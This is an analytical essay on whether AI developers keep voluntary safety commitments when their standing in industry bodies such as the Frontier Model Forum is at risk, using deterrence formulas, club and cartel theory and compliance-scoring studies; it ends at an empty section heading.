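# Whether AI Developers Keep Safety Commitments When Their Standing in Industry Bodies Is at Risk

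## AI developers' safety commitments and the bodies they belong to

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and, in some cases, hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. They made most of these promises at the invitation of governments, without being legally required to. Several of these companies belong to industry organisations that work on safety and can, in principle, suspend or expel members. It is an open question whether that possibility makes developers keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive.

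A developer that keeps a safety commitment mostly loses time. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that his company would put off pretraining a new model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that he called this a very substantial delay, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic announced the delay as its own decision. Another developer might have promised the other members of an industry body to finish a certain safeguard before training its next model. If that safeguard is running six weeks late and a rival is two months behind, the developer can wait and give up most of its lead, or go ahead and risk the body finding out and excluding it. Its managers can estimate the loss of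 six weeks' lead fairly well, but would find it much harder to put a figure on what the company would lose by being outside the body.

### The basic terms

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that a developer is not legally required to make. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2026, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. These are allegations, but they suggest that a safety assurance with no penalty attached can still carry some legal risk.

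Many developers set out their commitments in a safety framework, a published policy stating which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could give someone real help making a biological weapon, the developer might have to tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) before continuing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are examples. Each developer writes its own framework and can revise it.

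An industry body is any organisation of firms with shared rules, whether a consortium, a standards body or a self-regulatory organisation. A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes with powers granted by law. A firm's standing is its membership, rights and reputation within such a body, and exclusion means suspension or expulsion.

Standing in an industry body can matter to developers even when membership brings no money. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body for the most advanced models. He expected developers to want the "frontier" label that came with being tested. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes him calling it "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Hassabis was guessing at developers' motives while promoting his own scheme. Any threat of exclusion relies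 on a similar assumption, that firms want to be seen as members.

### Signatory lists, industry bodies and regulators

A developer has quite different things to lose as a signatory to a commitment, a member of an industry body or a company subject to a regulator, but discussions of AI governance often don't distinguish between the three.

Companies on a list of signatories pay no dues and hold no seats, so there is nothing to expel them from. A government could remove a company that broke its commitments, but the company would lose only its place on the list.

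An industry body can end a firm's membership. The firm could then lose benefits such as a seat on the board, access to information that outsiders do not see, and a role in writing standards that its competitors will later have to meet. But a firm can also resign, after which the body's rules no longer bind it.

A regulator can impose safety duties without a company's consent, and the company can escape them only by leaving the market. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for all frontier AI companies operating in the country, with a new regulator and "significant penalties" for non-compliance. It has yet to publish a draft law, a starting date or the thresholds for deciding which companies are covered, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei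 has also come to the view that legislation is necessary. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote on 30 November, in a passage quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from the news site Axios.

Some organisations are part industry body and part regulator. One is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes how the industry funds FINRA and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion from it is far more serious than expulsion from a trade association. Some AI executives cite FINRA as a model, but the arrangement depends heavily on that law.

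### What developers have promised since 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There were eight promises:

1. to test models before release, with internal and outside teams trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming);
2. to share information about risks with one another and with governments;
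3. to protect unreleased model weights against thieves and insiders;
4. to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. to develop ways, such as watermarks, of telling users that sound or images came from AI;
6. to publish what each model can do, what it cannot do and what people should use it for;
7. to give priority to research on risks to society;
8. to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

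The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that eight more companies made similar promises that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments. Most of the commitments also lack a numerical target or deadline, so a company could do very little and still claim to be working on them. Researchers have since tried to score the companies on their performance, however.

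The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, were more specific. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They included organizations from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China as well as the United States. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would define the thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, how the signatory would keep risks below them, and what it would do if a model reached them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

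On its face this is the strongest promise in the series, since it can require a company to give up a product. Its force depends on who decides whether the condition has been met, and that is mostly the company. The company sets the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate, assesses how close a model is to them, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. A developer could therefore move a threshold, publish its reasons, and still comply with the letter of the commitment. The commitments provide for no penalty and no organisation to rule on disputes.

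The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is backed by a statute, the AI Act, which sets binding duties, including safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models (CGTN, 2026). The code is a voluntary way for a developer to show that it meets those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models, who undertake to write a safety and security framework, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The code does not provide for fines, but the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual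 turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer that does not sign the code is still bound by the Act and has to prove its compliance some other way.

The next round of US commitments came on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new name for AI). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator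 is to check it again. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The external auditor is the most promising part of the Accord, because until now developers have done much of their own testing. But the Accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company will presumably hire its own auditor. The auditor's task is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they ran as it intended. The Accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. Nine weeks after the signing, an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan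 described "no new laws, no real enforcement".

Some of these companies signed again within six weeks. At the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the signatories did not agree on shared limits for risk. Google and Meta did not sign.

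Government sources differ on which companies endorsed the declaration. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, has nine and omits Sakana AI. The Canadian page says the declaration is open to new endorsements, which would explain added names but not a missing one. An organisation that collected membership fees would probably keep a clearer record of its members.

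The main American developers have signed these documents in different combinations:

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House Accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
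| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | No |

### The industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum, shown in the last column, is the nearest thing frontier developers have to an association of their own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is a non-profit that identifies good safety practice, supports research and helps members, governments and academics share information about severe risks, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. Member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives form its operating board.

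Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI in 2016. Its partners include companies, universities, charities and media organisations, which together produce guidance on the responsible use of AI.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want to create a third body. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the three were working on common standards (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The details come from unnamed sources who spoke to the technology publication The Information, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays them without independent verification. The founders would call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, model it on FINRA but without government oversight, and launch it by early 2027. It would have enforcement powers,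 which they have yet to set out. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting. If it does, an industry body would for the first time consider promises that its own members made to governments.

### How a threat of exclusion would work

An industry body cannot respond to a member's broken commitment until somebody discovers it. This is difficult for AI because much of what developers promise concerns work inside the company, such as testing unreleased models, securing model weights, or deciding to stop a training run. An outsider may see only the finished model and whatever the developer chooses to publish about it.

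The body must then agree that the conduct was a breach, which is hard when the developer wrote its own threshold, and be willing to act against a member whose fees help fund it. The people deciding may work for the member's competitors. They could welcome a rival's punishment or prefer to avoid setting a precedent that others might later use against them.

If the body excludes the firm, how much the firm loses depends on its membership value, which is what it gains each year from belonging. The firm may also face a reputational sanction, which is a loss, other than a fine or court order, that customers, investors, recruits or officials impose because they think worse of it. A large developer might gain little from a body's meetings but still be badly embarrassed by expulsion if people outside the industry notice.

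In the last step, the firm responds to the prospect of exclusion, usually before any vote. It can comply and accept the delay, rewrite the promise so that its conduct no longer breaks it, or leave voluntarily and avoid the hearing. Safety depends on the commitment's durability, meaning how long and how fully the firm keeps it once doing so is against its interests. A firm can remain a member in good standing for years while its promises grow steadily weaker.

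Compliance is also hard to interpret because a developer that joins a safety body and keeps its word may have been careful before it joined. In that case, the difference between members and non-members is a selection effect rather than a result of membership. For example, Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and put safety ahead of speed in its six-week delay, but nothing in Amodei's stated reasons suggests that it did so for fear of losing its membership.

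## When the threat of exclusion is enough to keep a firm to its promise

A firm that cares only about money will keep a promise if it expects to lose more from exclusion than it would gain by breaking the promise. The gain usually comes all at once, such as the profit from releasing a model several weeks earlier, whereas exclusion is uncertain and its losses are spread over many years.

A firm that breaks its promise gains G. The body detects the breach with probability p and, if it does, excludes the firm with probability e. If p is one half and e is one fifth, the firm runs a one in ten risk of exclusion. An excluded firm loses the yearly value of membership, V, this year and every year afterwards. Firms value a dollar next year less than a dollar today, by a discount factor d. If d is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents. The total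 loss in today's dollars is therefore V + dV + d²V + …, which equals V/(1 − d), or ten times V when d is 0.9.

The firm therefore keeps its promise if:

G ≤ p × e × V/(1 − d)

An industry body can try to raise p by inspecting its members, e by showing that it is willing to act, and V by giving members more benefits. It has much less influence over G and d, which depend mainly on how close the firm's rivals are and how far ahead its managers look.

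### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would gain $2 billion by breaking a commitment. The chance of detection is 0.5, the chance of exclusion after detection is 0.2, membership is worth $100 million a year and d is 0.9. Permanent membership is then worth $1 billion, and the expected loss from breaking the commitment is a tenth of that, $100 million, so the firm breaks it. Membership would have to be worth $2 billion a year, twenty times as much, for the threat of exclusion to deter the firm.

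Better monitoring wouldn't solve this problem. Even if the body were certain to detect the breach and expel the firm, the firm would lose $1 billion and gain $2 billion.

Now suppose that the body controls something the firm badly needs, so that V is $5 billion a year, and that it excludes offenders with probability 0.8. Permanent membership is then worth $50 billion and the overall risk of exclusion is 0.4, so the expected loss is $20 billion and the firm complies.

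A firm that thinks the next two years will decide the AI race might have a discount factor of 0.5. Membership for good is then worth only twice V, and three quarters of that value falls in the first two years. The threat becomes much weaker in both cases:

| Yearly membership value | Chance of exclusion once detected | d | Expected loss | Response to a $2 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.2 | 0.9 | $100 million | Breaks promise |
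| $100 million | 0.2 | 0.5 | $20 million | Breaks promise |
| $5 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 | $20 billion | Keeps promise |
| $5 billion | 0.8 | 0.5 | $4 billion | Keeps promise |

At d = 0.5, the body in the first case would need to offer $10 billion a year instead of $2 billion. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once, which would give them less reason to cooperate. A company that expects to win outright in two years does not have to worry about retaliation from rivals it would otherwise have to deal with for decades.

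### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats exclusion as permanent. If the body readmits the firm after three years, the firm loses about 2.7 years' worth of membership instead of ten, at d = 0.9. In the high-value case, the expected loss falls from $20 billion to about $5.4 billion, which is still enough to keep the firm to its promise.

Delay can weaken the threat more. If the body takes two years to reach a decision, the patient firm counts the loss at 81 per cent of its full value, but the firm with d = 0.5 counts it at only 25 per cent. The impatient firm's expected loss falls from $4 billion to $1 billion, so it breaks its promise. A body that gives the accused a long hearing and several appeals may treat them fairly but fail to deter an impatient firm.

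V must also be net of membership fees and the cost of following the rules, since an excluded firm saves both. If these costs exceed the benefits of membership, V is negative and the firm is better off expelled.

A firm acts on its own estimates of the probabilities, so if its managers are convinced that nobody will find out, the threat of exclusion won't deter them, however good the monitoring is. Some breaches also involve no calculation, and the threat can't deter a firm from doing something it doesn't recognise as a breach. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may spend too little on safety without foreseeing the consequences, and that a vague agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it.

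The firm's reputation can suffer as soon as outsiders hear of the breach, whether or not the body acts. This adds a separate loss that depends on p but not on e.

### What makes membership valuable

Club theory, which the economist James Buchanan set out in 1965, offers an explanation of where V comes from. A club good, such as a golf course or a toll road, is something that many people can enjoy at once but that its provider can withhold from outsiders. A public good, such as clean air, is also available to many people at once, but nobody can withhold it from outsiders.

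*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies the idea to voluntary environmental programmes. Firms in these programmes promise to pollute less than the law allows, and the lower pollution is a public good. In return they may use the programme's name, which is a club good because one member's use of it doesn't reduce its value to the others and non-members can't use it. Most of the burden on members comes from following the rules, and membership fees are often a small part of it.

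A safety body can offer a similar bargain, but only the benefits it can withhold count towards V. If its work persuades legislators that new regulation is unnecessary, or improves the industry's reputation, every developer benefits, including one that the body has just expelled. Private information about threats, a vote on standards and a label that customers look for do count, because the body can take them away. Askell and colleagues suggest early access to the newest computing hardware as a possible reward for responsible development. A body that controlled such access could have a very large V.

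Outsiders also have to care about the label. Potoski and Prakash warn that customers, investors and campaigners may fail to reward members, sometimes because each hopes that others will pay the extra cost. They also suggest that investors might give a chemical company no credit for joining a safety programme that its competitors have already joined, but penalise it for staying out. This would help a body trying to threaten exclusion, even if a company saw no benefit from membership in its sales figures until it lost that membership.

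Strict rules make membership in a club more valuable but keep some firms out. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe a tension in every club between attracting members and upholding standards. A bigger club is better known, which helps all its members. But if every firm in the industry belongs, customers can no longer use membership to tell which firms are careful. An AI body that wants every leading developer to join may therefore have to choose between weak rules and a smaller membership.

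Potoski and Prakash call outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions "swords". A club uses them to stop members from benefiting from its reputation without following its rules. Without them, a few cheats can damage that reputation for every member. The club's sponsor can also cheat by building a reputation for strict standards and then quietly relaxing them, since reputations are slow to change. Potoski and Prakash think outsiders are particularly likely to suspect industry associations of this.

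Some evidence suggests that a club's reputation can change its members' behaviour. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared about 3,700 American facilities, some of which had joined ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Joining meant setting up a management system and usually paying for an outside audit, at an initial cost of between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. Members complied better with government pollution rules than Potoski and Prakash estimate they would have without joining. Their estimate took account of each facility's earlier compliance record, and they tried to correct for selection effects.

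Potoski and Prakash attribute the improvement partly to the value of the ISO name, but say they have no direct evidence for the cause. The audits and new management systems could have helped even firms that cared little about the name. The sums were also tiny by the standards of frontier AI, and a concern for reputation that persuades a factory to spend $100,000 on better management may not persuade a developer to give up $2 billion.

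### Whether the body would carry out its threat

A high V has no effect if members think the body will never exclude anyone. But the body has good reasons to expel a firm after a serious breach. Doing so shows the public that the remaining members don't tolerate such conduct, and shows those members that they will be expelled if they do the same.

But the body also loses when it excludes a firm. Its rules then cover fewer of the most capable models, and it no longer receives the firm's fees or its information about new dangers. The excluded firm no longer has to follow the rules, so if it was careless about safety as a member, excluding it may make matters worse.

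The members bear these burdens only if they carry out the threat, so the body can easily promise severe punishment before a breach. Afterward, expulsion can't undo the harm, and the members would have to accept the burdens in return for a deterrent effect they may never notice. They may well accept an apology instead. If a firm can foresee this when deciding whether to break its promise, it will put e close to zero, whatever the body's rules are.

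One solution is to take the decision on exclusion away from the members. Potoski and Prakash describe clubs that use similar arrangements to prevent sponsors from weakening their standards. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative, an American forestry programme, has an external review board of 18 independent experts. The International Organization for Standardization requires large majorities to approve a change in a standard. An AI body could let an outside panel decide on exclusion, or require a large majority to block it, so that excluding a firm would be easier than doing nothing. The members would have to agree to this before they knew which of them would face possible exclusion first.

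### Why six members make the threat weaker

The Frontier Model Forum has six members. If they contribute equally, expelling one would cost it a sixth of its fees. Depending on which firm it expelled, the Forum could lose much more than a sixth of its knowledge about the most advanced models. A professional association with thousands of members would lose very little by expelling one.

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms. Some form a cartel and set the price that earns them the most. The others accept that price and produce as much as is profitable. Since the outsiders get the high price without restricting their output, they always earn more than the members.

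One might expect every member to leave, but a member that left would make the cartel smaller and the price lower. d'Aspremont and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a stable cartel:

1. No member would earn more by leaving, given that the cartel would then have one firm fewer (internal stability).
2. No outsider would earn more by joining, given that the cartel would then have one firm more (external stability).

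They prove that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel, though it may be small. In their numerical example, three is the only stable size whenever the industry has at least four firms. For an industry of six, their assumptions about cost and demand give these profits, in arbitrary units:

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
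|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 0.141 | 0.158 |
| 5 | 0.151 | 0.183 |
| 6 | 0.167 | None outside |

When three of six firms form a cartel, each member earns 0.133 and would earn 0.132 if it left, so it stays. Each outsider earns 0.142 and would earn 0.141 if it joined, so it stays out. All six would earn more, 0.167 each, if they all belonged, but any one of them could then earn 0.183 by leaving.

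Suppose that the six-firm cartel expels a member for cheating. Each remaining member's profit falls by about 9 per cent, from 0.167 to 0.151, while the expelled firm's profit rises by about 10 per cent. In this model, expulsion always hurts the remaining members because their profits rise with the size of the cartel. It hurts the expelled firm only if the cartel is small enough that no member would want to leave.

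A safety body resembles a cartel in that its members hold back while outsiders share some of the benefits. Outsiders gain if the members' caution prevents an accident that would have turned the public against AI, and they can win customers while the members are still testing. But d'Aspremont and colleagues assume that firms are identical and have only two options, and that a cartel offers its members no private benefits. A safety body can offer private benefits, but they must be valuable enough to outweigh the advantages of being outside.

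*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models agreements that no third party can force countries to keep. An industry body without legal powers has much the same problem, since it cannot force its members to keep their commitments. In one of the paper's two models, countries decide whether to sign, knowing how the others will respond. In the other, they deal with one another repeatedly and can use future cooperation as a reward or withdraw it as a punishment.

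Barrett requires the agreement in his repeated game to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that after a breach the countries must not all prefer to drop the punishment and start over. Many threats fail this test because punishment also hurts those who carry it out. The same test applies to an industry body, where after a breach all the members, including the offender, may prefer to carry on as before.

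In both models, as Barrett concludes, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. This is fairly encouraging for AI, since there are only a few leading developers and each can see that its conduct affects the rest. But economists working on such models usually find that only small coalitions are stable, especially when the potential gains from cooperation are large. The gains may be that large in AI if safety is as important as its advocates believe.

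Real treaties are often larger than these models predict. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that the average environmental agreement has 25 member countries and that more than three quarters have over five. Some agreements may attract many members because they require little beyond what countries would have done anyway. Others may offer benefits that the simple models leave out. A large membership therefore doesn't prove that a threat of exclusion is working.

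### Smaller penalties

A body that hesitates to expel a member might still fine it or suspend it for a year. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and fisheries for generations. She listed graduated sanctions, which rise with the number or seriousness of a member's offences, among the features that helped such communities last. Another of her principles, set out in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, is that monitors should be users of the resource or at least partly accountable to those users.

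Under Ostrom's approach, a first offender receives a penalty but remains a member, with a reason to behave better. Game theorists had often assumed that cooperation needed a harsher rule, the "grim trigger", under which a single breach ends everyone's cooperation.

In the formula, a smaller penalty can deter more if the body is much more likely to use it. At d = 0.9, permanent expulsion costs ten times as much as losing one year of membership, so a one-year suspension imposed with probability 0.8 deters as much as an expulsion imposed with probability 0.08. In the invented high-value case, the suspension has an expected cost of $2 billion, just enough to offset the gain. Where membership is worth only $100 million a year, the expected cost is $40 million and the firm ignores the threat, even though graduated sanctions can make it more believable.

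The historical evidence for graduated sanctions is mixed. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) examined the written rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. In the Dutch village of Exel in 1621, a commoner who kept too many sheep paid six stuivers per extra sheep for a first offence, double for a second, and an amount still to be decided for a third. But such rules were rare. The share of graduated sanctions was 7% in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and zero in England.

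Many of the rules had no written penalty. In the Dutch commons, 42 per cent of rule-making activities involved a sanction, and in the Spanish ones 45 per cent did, compared with 79 per cent in England, where commoners had less control over their rules. De Moor and colleagues suggest that people who helped to make the rules felt more responsible for keeping them. They also stress that punishment is expensive, especially if the offender refuses to pay and the matter goes to court.

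These records can't show how often neighbours shamed or shunned an offender without writing anything down. Commoners who met every year and depended on the same pasture for their living also probably had higher V and d than AI developers do. So the rarity of graduated sanctions in the archives doesn't mean that an AI body could manage without them. It does suggest that letting members write the rules might improve compliance, although developers might then write rules that require very little of them.

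### What the other firms do

G isn't fixed, because a firm's gain from breaking a promise depends on whether its rivals keep theirs. Askell and colleagues analyse this with a table of two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or cut corners. The following version uses invented figures, in billions of dollars, for the first firm's profit:

| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
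|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its promise | 5 | −2 |
| Firm breaks its promise | 8 | 0 |

The two firms face a collective action problem because each earns more by breaking its promise, whatever the other does. Both therefore break their promises and earn nothing, although each could have earned $5 billion if both had kept them.

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely. One is each company's trust that the other will cooperate. The other four are changes to the figures in the table: a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that cheats alone, and a worse result when both cheat.

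Exclusion mainly reduces what a firm gains by cheating while its rival keeps its promise. Suppose the firm expects exclusion to cost it $4 billion in that case. Its profit from cheating falls from $8 billion to $4 billion, which is less than the $5 billion it would earn by cooperating. But if both firms cheat, there may be nobody left who is willing to expel them, so the firm's profit in that case remains zero. The firm will then keep its promise only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

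Exclusion works best in an industry whose members already expect one another to comply. If that confidence disappears, the same formal penalty may no longer deter anyone. Askell and colleagues describe how trust can grow or collapse as each company responds to signs of the other's confidence or suspicion. They recommend that companies disclose more about their safety work, partly so that rivals can see they are keeping their word. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are closely matched, because a company then has more to gain by cheating and more to lose by cooperating alone.

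### Firms that act from conviction or habit

Companies don't only care about money. Their founders, employees and investors may sincerely want to avoid harming people. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this but treat companies as purely profit-seeking in order to study something close to a worst case. They also warn that this assumption can become self-fulfilling. If a developer's managers are constantly told that only penalties matter, they may come to regard a breach as acceptable whenever the company can bear the penalty.

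Potoski and Prakash describe a rival school of thought about voluntary programmes that emphasises shared norms. It holds that people in the same profession learn from one another what responsible conduct looks like, and that most want to live up to it. Potoski and Prakash also mention firms that break rules because they lack the staff or knowledge to follow them. Expelling such a firm might cut it off from the help it needs.

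The formula can include conviction as an additional amount, M, which is the most money the firm would give up to keep its promise for its own sake:

G ≤ M + p × e × V/(1 − d)

M doesn't depend on p or e, because the firm's managers know what they have done even if nobody else finds out. In the first invented case, the threat of exclusion offsets only $100 million of the $2 billion the firm would gain from breaking its promise, so the firm will comply only if its managers would give up the other $1.9 billion. Some managers might, but M may shrink if they leave the company or investors lose patience.

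A company with an established testing procedure may follow it out of habit, without asking each time whether it is worthwhile. Its managers will probably start to ask when the stakes are high enough to involve the board, for example when a safeguard threatens to delay a major release. A firm can therefore keep dozens of small promises out of habit and still break the first one that would seriously disrupt its business.

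With M in the formula, one could explain any act of compliance by saying that the firm must have cared enough. We can avoid this by looking at what firms do when the threat changes. If monitoring weakens or membership loses its value, a firm that complies only for fear of exclusion should start to break its promise, whereas one that acts out of conviction should still keep it.

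## How a broken safety commitment is detected

Detecting a breach takes two steps, which the formula in the previous section combined into a single event with probability p. Somebody has to find out what the firm did, and then show that it had promised something else. Both steps are difficult for AI developers' commitments because the wording is often vague, the evidence is usually private, and the firm tends to decide for itself what its promise means.

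### A vague promise and a testable one

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies "commit generally" to several aims, including protecting children. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that this could mean stopping a model from producing child sexual abuse material or monitoring how young children use it, which are very different tasks. The promise is so broad that a company would clearly break it only by doing almost nothing for children. Meta, for example, works with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for the partnerships, though a critic could just as reasonably call the encryption a breach.

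The companies also promised to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A company that runs such a programme breaks this promise if it refuses reports about its AI. Outsiders can check this because a company has to publish its programme's rules to attract participants. Salesforce cited its programme as evidence that it had kept the promise, but Wang and colleagues found no statement that the programme covered AI systems. A researcher could find out by reporting a flaw in one of Salesforce's AI systems.

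Precise wording is of little use when outsiders can't see the evidence. The White House commitments are fairly specific about model weights. A company should limit access to people who need it for their jobs and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights. But only the company knows who has access, and it has a good reason to keep the details private, since they could help a thief.

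A company and its assessors may agree on what the company did but disagree about what it promised. Meta committed to sharing information with other companies and governments, and claimed that it had done so by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because they counted only information that went beyond what a company tells the public. Their reading seems closer to the purpose of the commitment, but nobody has the authority to impose it on Meta. An industry body would need that authority before it could discipline a member.

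### Scoring companies on what they publish

Sixteen companies had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024, the last being Apple in July. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, and gave every company a one or a zero on each, for a total of 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

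Two of the researchers, working from the same documents, separately scored every item and gave a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The wording of the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements. Members of an industry body would probably disagree more often, since they also have commercial interests to protect.

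The average score was 53.3 per cent, though the abstract of the version Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 gives 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 indicators (83.3 per cent), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3 per cent). All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell the models. None received the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

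The companies did worst on securing their model weights. Wang and colleagues' abstract reports an average of 17 per cent, with eleven companies scoring zero, but their detailed scores show an average of 23 per cent, with ten scoring zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed among the zeros in the text. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each satisfied two of the three indicators.

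A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its commitment. It doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights very well, say nothing about it and score zero. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, and so have few weights to guard.

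A score of one doesn't prove that a company complied. The average for watermarking and related methods was 92 per cent, partly because companies whose models don't produce sound or images received full marks automatically. The eight companies whose models do produce them averaged 83.9 per cent. All sixteen companies received the point for joining a forum on AI safety because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group that a government agency had set up.

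The scores therefore mainly measure disclosure. An industry body that expelled members for low scores would be punishing them for not disclosing, and some of those firms might be careful. But if it acted only on breaches that members had disclosed, they would learn to disclose less. One way to address this is to make disclosure part of the commitment. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done to meet it. Anyone could then see whether a company had published its report, even if the contents remained difficult to check.

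### Members of the Frontier Model Forum and other signatories

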